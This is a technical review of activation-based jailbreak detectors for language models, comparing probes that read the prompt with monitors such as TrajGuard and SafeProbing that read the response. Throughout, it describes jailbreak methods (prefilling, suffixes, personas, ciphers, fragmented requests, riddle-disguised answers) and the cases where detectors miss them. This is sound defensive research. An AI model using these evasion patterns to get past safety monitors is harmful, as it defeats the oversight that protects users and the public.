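Both linear probes were trained the same way, with mean pooling. At test time, one still used the mean, while the other used the highest value of a running average in which the current token and the previous average each count for half. That change cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0%, but the probe then flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

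An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving a vector y for each token. In its simplest form, the score is

score = Σ exp(q·y) × (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

The sums run over the prompt's tokens. Training sets q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines how harmful it looks. A short request can dominate the score if its tokens get large weights, but in a very long prompt, thousands of small weights can still outweigh it. Applying the weights within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window's score largely solved that problem. Maximum pooling can fail badly on long prompts, though, and one design that relied heavily on it flagged 82% of ordinary ones.

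The probe missed only 2.4% of these attacks, whose jailbreak methods the team had kept out of training. This result, from a production model in one domain, is strong evidence for pooled prompt-stage detectors. It doesn't measure the gain over a final-token probe, because Kramár and colleagues didn't include one in this comparison.

### Why the final token can mislead

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the last of the markers after it. This split may explain Doda's misses. Removing those markers cut the refusal rate for AdvBench requests from 96% to 59% on Llama-3-8B, so the markers seem to help trigger refusal.

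To test whether the two signals play different roles, the team took a direction in the activations from each position. They then added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction switched many answers to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No". The directions therefore differ in how they affect the model's answers about harm, even though either can make it refuse an ordinary request.

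A final-token probe trained on plain requests can separate harmful from benign ones by detecting refusal, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the benign ones. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal would then lower the probe's score even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Doda didn't test this explanation. Moving a probe to the end of the user's message doesn't always improve detection, since Fomin's probe caught more of HarmBench at the final prompt token than at the end of the message.

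The harmfulness direction may also partly reflect something other than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the score along a similar direction depended mainly on which token ended the instruction. Prompts in harmful and harmless datasets are often punctuated differently, and a direction taken from the last token can reflect that difference. Punctuation explains the steering results less convincingly, because there the direction changed the model's answer about harm.

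*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the tokens that cause refusal by copying activations from a harmful prompt, such as "How to make a bomb?", into the same position of a matching harmless one, such as "How to make a cake?", and checking whether the model then refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect peaked in the middle layers just after the harmful word, weakened over later tokens, and partly recovered at the last one. So refusal begins earlier than a neat split between two positions would suggest, which fits Zhao and colleagues' own warning that the signals could be interleaved.

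This matters for attacks that add text after the request. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can change the final token's activation but not the activations of the request tokens. Hu and colleagues' detector, which reads activations across several layers and many tokens, flagged over 85% of GCG suffix attacks and over 97% of attacks from AutoDAN, an algorithm that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts. Its training data deliberately excluded both methods, and its threshold allowed it to flag 10% of XSTest prompts. A template placed before the request can change the activation of every request token, because those tokens can attend to it.

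### Jailbreaks that also hide the harm

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It reads the activation at the last token of the instruction, measures at each layer how much more it points towards the average for harmful examples than the average for harmless ones, and averages these differences across layers. The harmful and harmless averages are each computed from only 100 examples. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks that Latent Guard caught, with results for Llama Guard 3, which reads the text, in brackets.

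| Model | Optimised suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 (100) | 100 (76) | 42 (0) |
| Llama-3-8B | 91 (99) | 100 (50) | 65 (7) |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 (98) | 54 (91) | 75 (18) |

Persuasion attacks, which rephrase a request to make it sound justified, were often the hardest for Latent Guard to detect. Some of them moved the activation to the harmless side, while suffixes and templates worked mainly by weakening refusal. Latent Guard also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of content. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, it caught about a third of the unsafe messages with Llama-3 or Qwen2. The token it reads may work better for detecting some attacks, but a detector built from 200 examples still depends heavily on what those examples cover.

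*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between attacks when measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A persona jailbreak called DAN left harmfulness high and lowered refusal. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, pushed harmfulness below zero. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both signals until the prompts looked almost benign. The harmfulness signal returned once the model was writing its answer, which is the best argument here for waiting until then to check for harm.

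Chua and colleagues read harmfulness and refusal at one prompt token each, so their results don't show whether other tokens in the PAIR and CodeAttack prompts still carried signs of harm. In one worked example from *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the prompt hid a request in an invented scenario, and the tokens tied to the request still raised the detector's score on all three models tested. This suggests that some attacks leave signs of harm at those tokens, but one example isn't enough to show how often this happens.

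Probes that read the whole prompt also miss harmful requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked cyberattack requests into stories, Kramár and colleagues' sliding-window attention probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the text of the same prompts, missed 21%. Many of the stories that the probe missed evidently contained enough information to reveal the attack, but it isn't clear whether a better probe could find that information in the activations.

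A miss at the final token therefore doesn't show that the prompt's activations lack the signal. A fair comparison sets a generation-stage detector against a prompt-stage detector that uses all the prompt's tokens, with pooling and the threshold chosen equally carefully for both. Otherwise, the comparison may attribute to the response an advantage that comes simply from reading hundreds of tokens instead of one.

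## How does a generation-stage detector work, and why might it see more?

A detector that waits for the response might detect more because a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, however well the prompt hides the request. A story, a cipher or a block of code can disguise a request for a poison recipe, but a useful answer still has to give the ingredients and the steps.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker cuts a harmful question into fragments, hides them in a codebase as the return values of short functions, and asks the model to join them and answer. No single line of the prompt contains the question. As the model responds, it often rejoins the fragments in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data, and the classifier can catch the attack at that point.

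Attackers can disguise the answer too. Some testers of Anthropic's classifiers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles. In one illustration, the prompt describes "winter's breath" as the union of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the response explains how to make it. The response is about hydrochloric acid, but on its own it looks like a fantasy recipe. Reading the response's activations may help because they can contain information from the prompt, including the key to the riddle, though a probe must learn to use that information.

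Disguising an answer also tends to make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. So the argument holds only in a weaker form, which is that a useful answer must state its content in a way the attacker can decode, though not necessarily in plain language.

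### What can the response add to the prompt?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt leads to the same response. In principle, the response then adds no information, because anyone with the prompt and the model's weights could compute it in advance. An ideal prompt-stage detector could therefore do as well as any detector that waits for the response.

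A linear probe is limited because it takes only one weighted sum of the activations the model has computed so far. Each response token adds another pass through all the layers. If a request is written in a cipher, the model may not have worked it out by the end of the prompt in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. But to write a relevant answer, the model has to represent the request's meaning, even if the answer is also in cipher. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for TrajGuard's results on cipher attacks, though they didn't test it separately.

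Under greedy decoding, waiting for the response can only make existing information easier to extract with a detector that uses little compute. A more powerful prompt-stage detector might extract it without waiting.

With random sampling, the same prompt can produce different responses. Suppose a jailbreak makes the model comply in 30% of samples and refuse in the rest. A prompt-stage detector has to classify all of these samples the same way. If it flags the prompt, it wrongly flags the 70% that are refusals, and if it passes the prompt, it misses the 30% that are harmful. A generation-stage detector can distinguish harmful responses from refusals because it reads the response that the model produced.

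This advantage applies only when the label describes the response or the success of the attack, because the request is equally harmful in every sample. An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If each response has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so a service may want to block the prompt even though most individual responses would be harmless.

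Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard only with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Any benefit from reading the response therefore didn't come from seeing how a random choice turned out.

### Refusal can fade as harm appears

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study that followed activations through a whole response, shows why the choice of probe matters. The researchers trained probes on the last token of harmful prompts, such as "how to steal personal information", and of harmless rewrites, such as "how to protect personal information". On Llama-2-7B, the probes' accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer on. The researchers then tracked the probes' scores at each token of the response.

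When the model refused a plain harmful request, the first few response tokens scored on the harmful side. The response to an AutoDAN jailbreak also began with a refusal that scored on the harmful side, but the scores moved away from that side later, when the model began to give useful instructions for the harmful task. With DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction, the scores stayed on the safe side throughout.

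The probe scored the AutoDAN response as safer as the response became more dangerous, probably because it mostly measured whether the model was refusing rather than how harmful the response was. When He, Xu and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words from the model's vocabulary, the safe end matched words such as "Sure" and "Yes", and the harmful end matched "cannot" and "Sorry". This pattern was clearest for two of the three types of probe.

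A probe trained on plain prompts can rely on refusal, which a jailbreak may suppress, so a developer can't assume that a probe trained at the end of the prompt will work on the response. JailbreakLens shows only one example of each pattern, which is thin evidence, but it illustrates how a detector could read more tokens and still miss the harm.

### Why the first words matter

Many models refuse or comply within the first few words. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) link successful jailbreaks to "shallow" safety training, a description they take from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. Shallow training mainly affects the opening of the response. The model learns to start with words such as "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows. If the response starts differently,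 the training does little to make the model refuse later.

A prefilling attack exploits this by supplying the opening words of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it. If the attacker writes "Sure, here are the steps:", the model has to continue from an opening that agrees to help, past the point where it would normally refuse.

A prefill attack has different effects on detectors that read the prompt and detectors that read the response. The prefill can't change any activation before it, so a probe at the marker that opens the model's turn gives the same score with or without the prefill. If the request is undisguised, that probe may catch an attack that the model fails to refuse. But a probe attached to the last token before generation will read the end of the prefill instead.

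An opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" also begins many harmless answers, so it gives a generation-stage detector evidence of compliance but little evidence of harm. This fits the earlier finding that SafeSwitch's compliance probe improved a few tokens into the response, while its probe for harmful instructions got worse.

An initial refusal doesn't guarantee a safe response either. He, Xu and colleagues found responses that began with an apology and then gave the harmful content after a "However". A detector that read only the first sentence would miss that content.

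### TrajGuard: measuring drift towards a harmful region

TrajGuard tracks such changes. Liu and colleagues fitted its benign and malicious regions to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. They left out harmful responses because models refuse many malicious instructions and complete answers are often unavailable. At each response token, the method works as follows.

1. In each of eight layers, TrajGuard averages the activations of the last three tokens and uses PCA to reduce the result to 64 numbers, z.
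2. It measures how far z is from the centre of each region, using the Mahalanobis distance d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)). Here μ is the region's centre and Σ describes its spread in each direction.
3. It subtracts one distance from the other: r = d(benign) − d(malicious). A positive value means that the activation is closer to the malicious region.
4. It averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then averages the results over the eight layers.
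5. It adds this new average, r̄, to a running score: p = 0.8 × previous p + 0.2 × r̄. The score starts at 0.
6. It raises an alert when p has reached the threshold at three tokens in a row.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a region's centre, relative to the region's usual spread. Suppose z is (3, 2). The benign region is centred on (0, 0), with typical spreads of 1 and 2, so the distance is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2. The malicious region is centred on (4, 2), with spreads of 2 and 1, so the distance is √(0.5² + 0²) = 0.5. The benign distance minus the malicious distance, r, is 2.7, so z is closer to the malicious region.

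The running score makes the detector react to lasting changes. If r̄ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, p rises to 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7 and 7.4 over six tokens. With a threshold of 5, the alert comes at the sixth token. If r̄ returns to 0 after one token, p peaks at 2 and the detector raises no alert.

An alert pauses generation while a judge model reads the prompt and the unfinished answer, and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. In the main tests, the guarded model served as its own judge. If the verdict is unsafe, the system stops the response. Otherwise, it resets the running score to 0 and resumes generation.

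TrajGuard relies heavily on its judge, a model that reads text, to limit false positives. In a test on Vicuna-7B, using the activation monitor without the judge added about 18 percentage points to the false positive rate on benign prompts, compared with 1 point for the full system. The full system's results therefore can't show how well the activations would do alone.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt to Llama-2-7B sets up a science fiction story and includes an instruction to begin the response with a sentence offering a tutorial on manipulating people. The model starts to write that sentence, the running score crosses the threshold after the sixteenth token, and the judge stops the response before any tutorial appears.

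### What does the drift show?

Liu and colleagues observed a drift from near the benign region towards the malicious one, which began at different times in different models. The average score for jailbreaks rose almost immediately on Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. Early fragments of the harmful responses already resembled full responses.

This supports the argument from disclosure, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two stages. Each curve starts from the end of the prompt alone, so the drift doesn't show what a detector that pooled the whole prompt would have found.

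Some of the drift may also come from the topic. On Vicuna-7B, TrajGuard called its judge an average of 0.06 times per prompt on Alpaca's ordinary instructions but 0.47 times on XSTest. A harmless answer about a sensitive subject can evidently move towards the malicious region too, so closeness to that region doesn't prove that an answer is harmful.

TrajGuard detected DeepInception attacks, although it took longer to detect them than any others. This seems to conflict with JailbreakLens, whose example stayed on the safe side throughout. The two methods may measure different things. TrajGuard's malicious region comes from the tokens of malicious instructions, so it may capture more of their content, while the JailbreakLens probe reflects signs of refusal at the last token. Neither team tested this explanation.

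TrajGuard has no trained classifier, but it still depends on data. Liu and colleagues used a separate set of jailbreaks to choose the eight layers, and the regions depend on the instructions used to build them. They warn that specialised fields or new attacks may require new reference data.

### SafeProbing: would a disclaimer fit here?

SafeProbing gets the same kind of information from the model's output probabilities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a warning about it. They took this as a sign that the model can still recognise the harm while it writes. SafeProbing measures how likely the model would be to write such a warning, without waiting for one to appear.

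At a random 20% of the response's tokens, the system adds "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished response. It then calculates how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i of the phrase, given everything before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the phrase. A low loss means the phrase is a likely continuation. After a harmless soup recipe, the phrase would be out of place, so the loss should be high. The system stops the response if the loss falls below 2.0 (an average probability of about 14% per token) at any check. For AutoDAN attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, the median of the lowest loss in each response was 0.35, or about 70% per token.

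The wording of the phrase affects the score. On the same attacks, the mean loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". The method therefore measures how natural the phrase sounds as well as whether the content is harmful.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues first tested this on unmodified models, where it already worked fairly well. For the full version, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model to make the disclaimer more likely after harmful responses and less likely after harmless ones. The original model still writes the answer, so the fine-tuning doesn't affect the quality of the response.

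SafeProbing uses the final layer's activations indirectly, through the output probabilities that the model computes from them. But it first makes the model process an extra phrase that works like a question about the draft, whereas a probe on the ordinary response tokens reads activations computed without that phrase. Similarly, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that models asked to classify a prompt detected harm that the probes had missed.

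The timing of the checks also matters. With AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of prompts that led to a safe outcome was 26.7% with no defence, 28.8% with one check at the end and 96.0% with checks during generation. On Mistral-7B, however, one check at the end gave 86.9%. Some of the improvement is expected, because more checks give the system more chances to raise an alarm. But on Qwen, the losses for harmful and harmless responses also overlapped less with checks during generation, so the extra checks did more than increase the number of alarms.

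### Learning token scores from whole-response labels

Unlike TrajGuard, trained probes have to learn token scores from labels for whole responses. The simplest method gives each token the label of its response. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on the history of chemistry, but only one then explains how to make a nerve agent. The shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one answer and harmless in the other, so training pushes its scores towards 50%.

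Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving some tokens more weight than others. They first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score s at each position. The weight of position t in the training loss is

weight at t = exp(s at t) / Σ exp(s at each position)

The table shows the effect for an invented exchange with three positions. The loss measures how badly the score at a position fits the label, and training adjusts the detector to reduce the weighted total.

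| Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted total | | 0.08 | 2.99 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. If the exchange is harmless, a single high score produces almost the entire loss. This suits a streaming system, in which one alarm ends the response.

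In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average like TrajGuard's, which requires storing only one number. In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both worked best.

These probes are trained on whole exchanges, including the user's tokens, and nothing in the method requires the high scores to fall in the response. If a prompt contains a clear sign of harm, the probes can learn to give the prompt high scores, so their results don't isolate the value of reading the response.

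Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a detector that takes only response tokens as input, although their activations still contain information from the prompt. It is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward as it reads. At each token it produces a hazard, q. The term comes from survival statistics, where it means the chance that an event happens now if it hasn't happened yet. The detector combines the hazards into a cumulative risk:

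R = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₜ)

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at each of the first 20 tokens and 0.3 at each token after that. R is 0.18 after 20 tokens, 0.43 after 21 and 0.60 after 22. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector fires at token 22.

Training compares the final value of R with the label for the whole response, so individual tokens don't need labels. Because the network can spread the hazard over the response in any way that gives the right total, the moment when R crosses the threshold doesn't show exactly where the harmful content begins, as Garg and colleagues point out.

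TRACE's R also can't fall, whereas TrajGuard's running score drops when the response moves back towards the benign region. This helps when an attacker mixes harmful steps with harmless text, because the harmless text can't lower R. But very small hazards also add up. At 0.002 per token, R reaches 0.63 after 500 tokens, so the network has to learn hazards well below 0.002 for long harmless answers.

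TRACE also sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns, called concepts, so that people can inspect what led to an alarm. The concepts add little to detection. On Qwen3-8B, removing them changed the F1 score by at most 0.007.

The segment-level probes of He, Sel and colleagues average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of text. A harmless chemistry answer might have one window that scores 6 because it contains a technical term, while the next seven highest each score −2. A rule that used only the maximum score would trigger an alarm, but the mean of the eight is −1, which doesn't. Both rules would flag a harmful answer with eight windows that score 2.

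Averaging makes short harmful passages easier to miss. If two windows score 6 and six score −2, the mean is 0, and the detector may miss the two windows that contain all the attacker needs. The probe also worked better when it read the outputs of a layer's attention and feed-forward parts than when it read the running sum that earlier sections call the activation.

### How false alarms add up

A prompt-stage detector can make one false alarm per prompt. A generation-stage detector may check hundreds of tokens, and any of them can set it off. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

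1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a detector checks every token and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would interrupt about 10% of harmless answers that are 100 tokens long, 39% at 500 tokens and 86% at 2,000. To interrupt only 1% of harmless 500-token answers, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per check. SafeProbing has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it makes about 100 checks in a 500-token answer.

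A persistence rule, like TrajGuard's requirement of three high scores in a row, prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the checks were independent. If each check had an independent 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row at any given point would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. But neighbouring tokens have nearly all their context in common, so whatever causes a high score at one token is likely to affect the next. Smoothing strengthens this dependence, because two neighbouring eight-token windows share seven tokens.

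The table compares independent scores with clustered ones for a harmless response of 500 tokens. In both cases, 0.1% of tokens score high on average. In the clustered case, a token that follows a high-scoring one has a 90% chance of scoring high too.

| Rule for an alarm | Independent scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 39% | 5% |
| Three high scores in a row | 0.00005% | 4% |

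Clustering lowers the rate for the simple rule, because the same number of high scores falls in fewer responses. It also removes most of the benefit of waiting for three high scores, since a cluster usually lasts long enough to trigger the alarm.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of high scores that TrajGuard requires on Vicuna-7B. The system added 8.9 percentage points to the false positive rate when it required one high score, 1.5 points when it required three, and 0.8 when it required five. These figures include the judge's decisions, so they don't measure the monitor alone. Requiring more high scores clearly reduced false positives, but by far less than the calculation for independent scores would suggest. Raising the requirement from three to five also doubled the attack success rate.

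The same problem affects the choice of threshold. Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's threshold so that 0.5% of scores on benign validation data exceed it, aiming to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%. If these are scores for single tokens, the two rates are different. If the scores were also independent, about 47% of harmless 128-token responses would cross the threshold at least once, before the persistence rule and the judge reduce the number of interruptions.

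Counting alarms per response is safer because it requires no assumption about how the scores are related. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In some of their tests, Garg and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most harmful responses while flagging at most 5% of harmless ones in held-out data.

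Even a threshold set this way depends on the length of the responses used to set it. On S-Eval, one of Garg and colleagues' two benchmarks, most of TRACE's false alarms came from the longest fifth of harmless responses. The same was true of Kelp, an earlier streaming detector they used for comparison. A developer who sets the threshold on short answers should expect more false alarms when the model writes long ones.

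## Do generation-stage signals transfer better to unseen attack families?

TrajGuard and SafeProbing stop most jailbreaks from attack families absent from their training data, which is good evidence that signals in the response can carry over to new attacks. Neither paper compares its method with a prompt-stage detector that reads activations, so these results don't show whether signals in the response carry over better than signals in the prompt.

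### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To isolate the effect of waiting for the response, researchers would need to compare two detectors that differ only in the tokens they read.

1. Run every attack and every harmless prompt through one model with no defence, and save the activations for both the prompt and the response.
2. Label each exchange by whether the response is harmful. Train two probes of the same type on the same exchanges and labels, one reading the prompt's tokens and the other the response's tokens.
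3. Choose the layer and the pooling rule for each probe by the same procedure. The best layer may differ between prompt and response, so forcing both probes onto one layer could handicap either.
4. Keep one whole attack family out of training, layer choice and threshold setting. Repeat this for every family.
5. Set each threshold so that the probe flags the same share of harmless conversations, such as 1%.
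6. For each family left out, report the share of successful attacks that each probe flags. Report the attacks that the model refused separately.

Comparing probes at different false positive rates can make one look better when it isn't. Suppose a prompt-stage probe catches 60% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and a generation-stage probe catches 75% at a rate of 5%. If the prompt-stage probe would also catch 75% at 5%, the difference comes entirely from the thresholds.

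Equal false positive rates are also hard to achieve. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt-stage detectors on four models and twelve attack families. It set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Two detectors with the same nominal false positive rate can therefore have very different actual rates, so a fair comparison has to measure the rate on fresh, realistic conversations.

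The same study shows why detectors should be scored separately on each attack family, since an average over twelve families can hide two problems. Some detectors had a high AUROC but caught few attacks from a particular family at a low false positive rate. Changing a detector's reference data to improve its coverage of one family could also reduce its coverage of others.

An attack family also needs enough variety in its requests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released examples of one suffix attack repeated the same harmful request and differed mainly in the suffix, so they built a new set with 850 different requests. On the original examples, a detector that recognised only the repeated request could appear to recognise the whole attack method.

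The last condition, separate scores for successful attacks, can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the model complies with 40 of 100 attempts from a family left out of training, and that the two probes produce these invented counts:

| | Prompt-stage probe | Generation-stage probe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among 40 successful attacks | 24 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
| Flagged among 60 refused attacks | 46 (77%) | 0 (0%) |
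| Flagged among all 100 attempts | 70 (70%) | 36 (36%) |

The generation-stage probe misses 4 of the attacks that produced harmful answers, while the prompt-stage probe misses 16. The prompt-stage probe does almost twice as well over all attempts, but its 46 extra flags are on requests the model refused anyway. Those flags may be useful to a service that wants to block harmful requests, but they prevent no harmful output.

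### The closest studies

A search of recent papers found no study that meets all these conditions, though one may exist. Kirch and colleagues (2024) held out whole attack methods, but their probes read only the prompt. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) tracks how a classifier's performance changes with the position of the output token it reads.

Han and colleagues ran the closest test to a matched comparison. They moved SafeSwitch's two probes from the last prompt token to a few tokens into the response, keeping the model and the type of probe the same, and only the compliance probe improved. They report F1 scores above 90% and conclude that the activations contain enough information for accurate predictions before the model starts to write, so reading the response can add little on familiar data. They also report that SafeSwitch performs well on queries it hadn't seen in training, but a new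 query can still use a familiar attack method, so this result doesn't establish transfer to unseen attack families.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well signals from the start of the response transfer. Its detector uses the activations just after the first response token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. The researchers trained the detector on one dataset at a time and tested it on four others. On Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score averaged 73 on familiar datasets and 52 on unfamiliar ones. On Qwen3-8B, the averages were 77 and 63.

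The score of 52 is weaker than it may seem. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that F1 is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, so a classifier that gave every response the same label would score between 38 and 42 on three of the five Llama datasets. A detector that reads the response can therefore also lose much of its accuracy on new data. But this is limited evidence about unseen attack families, because the datasets also differ in topic and format, and the detector read only one token of the response.

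ForeSight transferred better than three other trained detectors, including a version of Latent Guard that reads the first response token. This comparison tests ways of processing early signals in the response, so we can't tell from it whether a probe on the prompt would have transferred worse.

A detector that reads only the first response token may be using information that was available at the end of the prompt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Probes on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, but the signal had already risen sharply at the end of the prompt.

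Later in the response, the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of stage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compares two kinds of probe at several points in a response. One reads the activation at the last generated token. The other reads the activation at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Probes on the inserted marker reached over 99.5% accuracy on validation data, while activations at the last generated token didn't clearly separate harmful from harmless text.

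A probe that reads only the ordinary response tokens might therefore do badly in a matched comparison even if the response contains a strong signal elsewhere. Probing the wrong place in the prompt can also make the prompt look less informative than it is, as Doda's work on the final prompt token suggests.

### TrajGuard on twelve attacks

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of a detector that reads activations during generation. They applied twelve attack methods to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tried the resulting attacks on four models. The methods include optimised suffixes, role-play templates, ciphers, translation into other languages, and ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness score.

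TrajGuard's regions and threshold come from data without jailbreaks, which supports the claim that it transfers to new attacks. Liu and colleagues did use jailbreaks to choose its layers. Those jailbreaks shared no prompts or templates with the test set, but some may have belonged to the same broad families.

The table shows the average attack success rate over the twelve methods, in percent. The last column shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that TrajGuard blocked:

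share blocked = (success rate without defence − success rate with defence) / success rate without defence

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard | Share blocked by TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 93 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 | 87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 | 93 |

The paper's headline figure, an average defence rate of 95%, is 100% minus the remaining attack success rate, averaged over the models. It includes attacks that the models would have refused without TrajGuard, such as nearly all the AIM attempts on Llama-2. The share blocked excludes these and is still high, so TrajGuard stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

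The comparison with the guard models is less informative about the prompt and response stages, because the systems also differ in the type of input they use and how they reach a decision. In this test, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard read only the text of the prompt, although both can also classify responses. TrajGuard reads activations during the response and passes its alerts to a judge model that reads text.

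Even with those differences, the gap between TrajGuard and Qwen3Guard is small, and Qwen3Guard does slightly better on Mistral. Qwen3Guard let no successful AutoDAN, AIM or ICA attacks through on any model (ICA puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt). On Mistral, TrajGuard let through 12%, 6% and 11% of attempts with those methods, respectively.

TrajGuard stopped more attacks than Qwen3Guard when the prompt hid the request in a story or spread it over a conversation. DeepInception, which uses a story, succeeded in 31% to 35% of attempts against Qwen3Guard and 6% to 19% against TrajGuard. ActorAttack, which uses a conversation, succeeded in 19% to 21% of attempts against Qwen3Guard and 5% to 14% against TrajGuard. We would expect this if the response reveals a harmful purpose that the prompt's text conceals.

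TrajGuard also achieved its lower attack success rates on Vicuna while flagging fewer harmless prompts. It added 1.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on XSTest, while Qwen3Guard added 12.4 and Llama Guard 3 added 8.4. Liu and colleagues report this comparison only for Vicuna, so we don't know whether it holds on Mistral, where the attack success rates were closer.

A prompt-stage detector that uses activations would have been a stronger baseline. Doda's trajectory model, also trained only on plain prompts, flagged 97% to 98% of requests in unfamiliar jailbreak templates before the language model had written anything. That figure isn't comparable with TrajGuard's, because the attacks differ and Doda counted flagged prompts rather than harmful responses prevented. But it shows that prompt-stage detectors can also catch jailbreaks without training on them.

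### How much of the result comes from the judge?

Without its judge, TrajGuard raises the false positive rate on Vicuna by 18.4 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the monitor alone would stop. They also tested the judge without the monitor, running it every 40 tokens. This version raised the false positive rate by 1.0 point, the same as the full system, but they don't report its attack success rate either.

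Without those figures, the high share of blocked attacks has two possible explanations. The monitor may find harmful responses that the judge would miss if it checked at fixed intervals, or the judge may do nearly all the detection, with the monitor mainly saving it from reading every response.

Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded about 5% of the time with TrajGuard in place, which suggests the method still works on a larger model. But Liu and colleagues don't report a success rate for this model without a defence, so we can't calculate what share of attacks TrajGuard blocked.

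### Do ciphers reveal themselves in the response?

Liu and colleagues argue that a model has to work out what a ciphered request means to answer it. If so, ciphers should be one of the best cases for a generation-stage detector. As evidence, they note that TrajGuard reduces the average success rate of cipher attacks to about 14%.

That figure is low partly because the attacks didn't work very often to begin with. The table shows the percentage of cipher attacks that succeeded. The last column uses Qwen3Guard, further trained on examples of cipher and DeepInception attacks, in place of TrajGuard's usual judge.

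| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard on the prompt | TrajGuard | TrajGuard with retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 39 | 25 | 13 | 7 |

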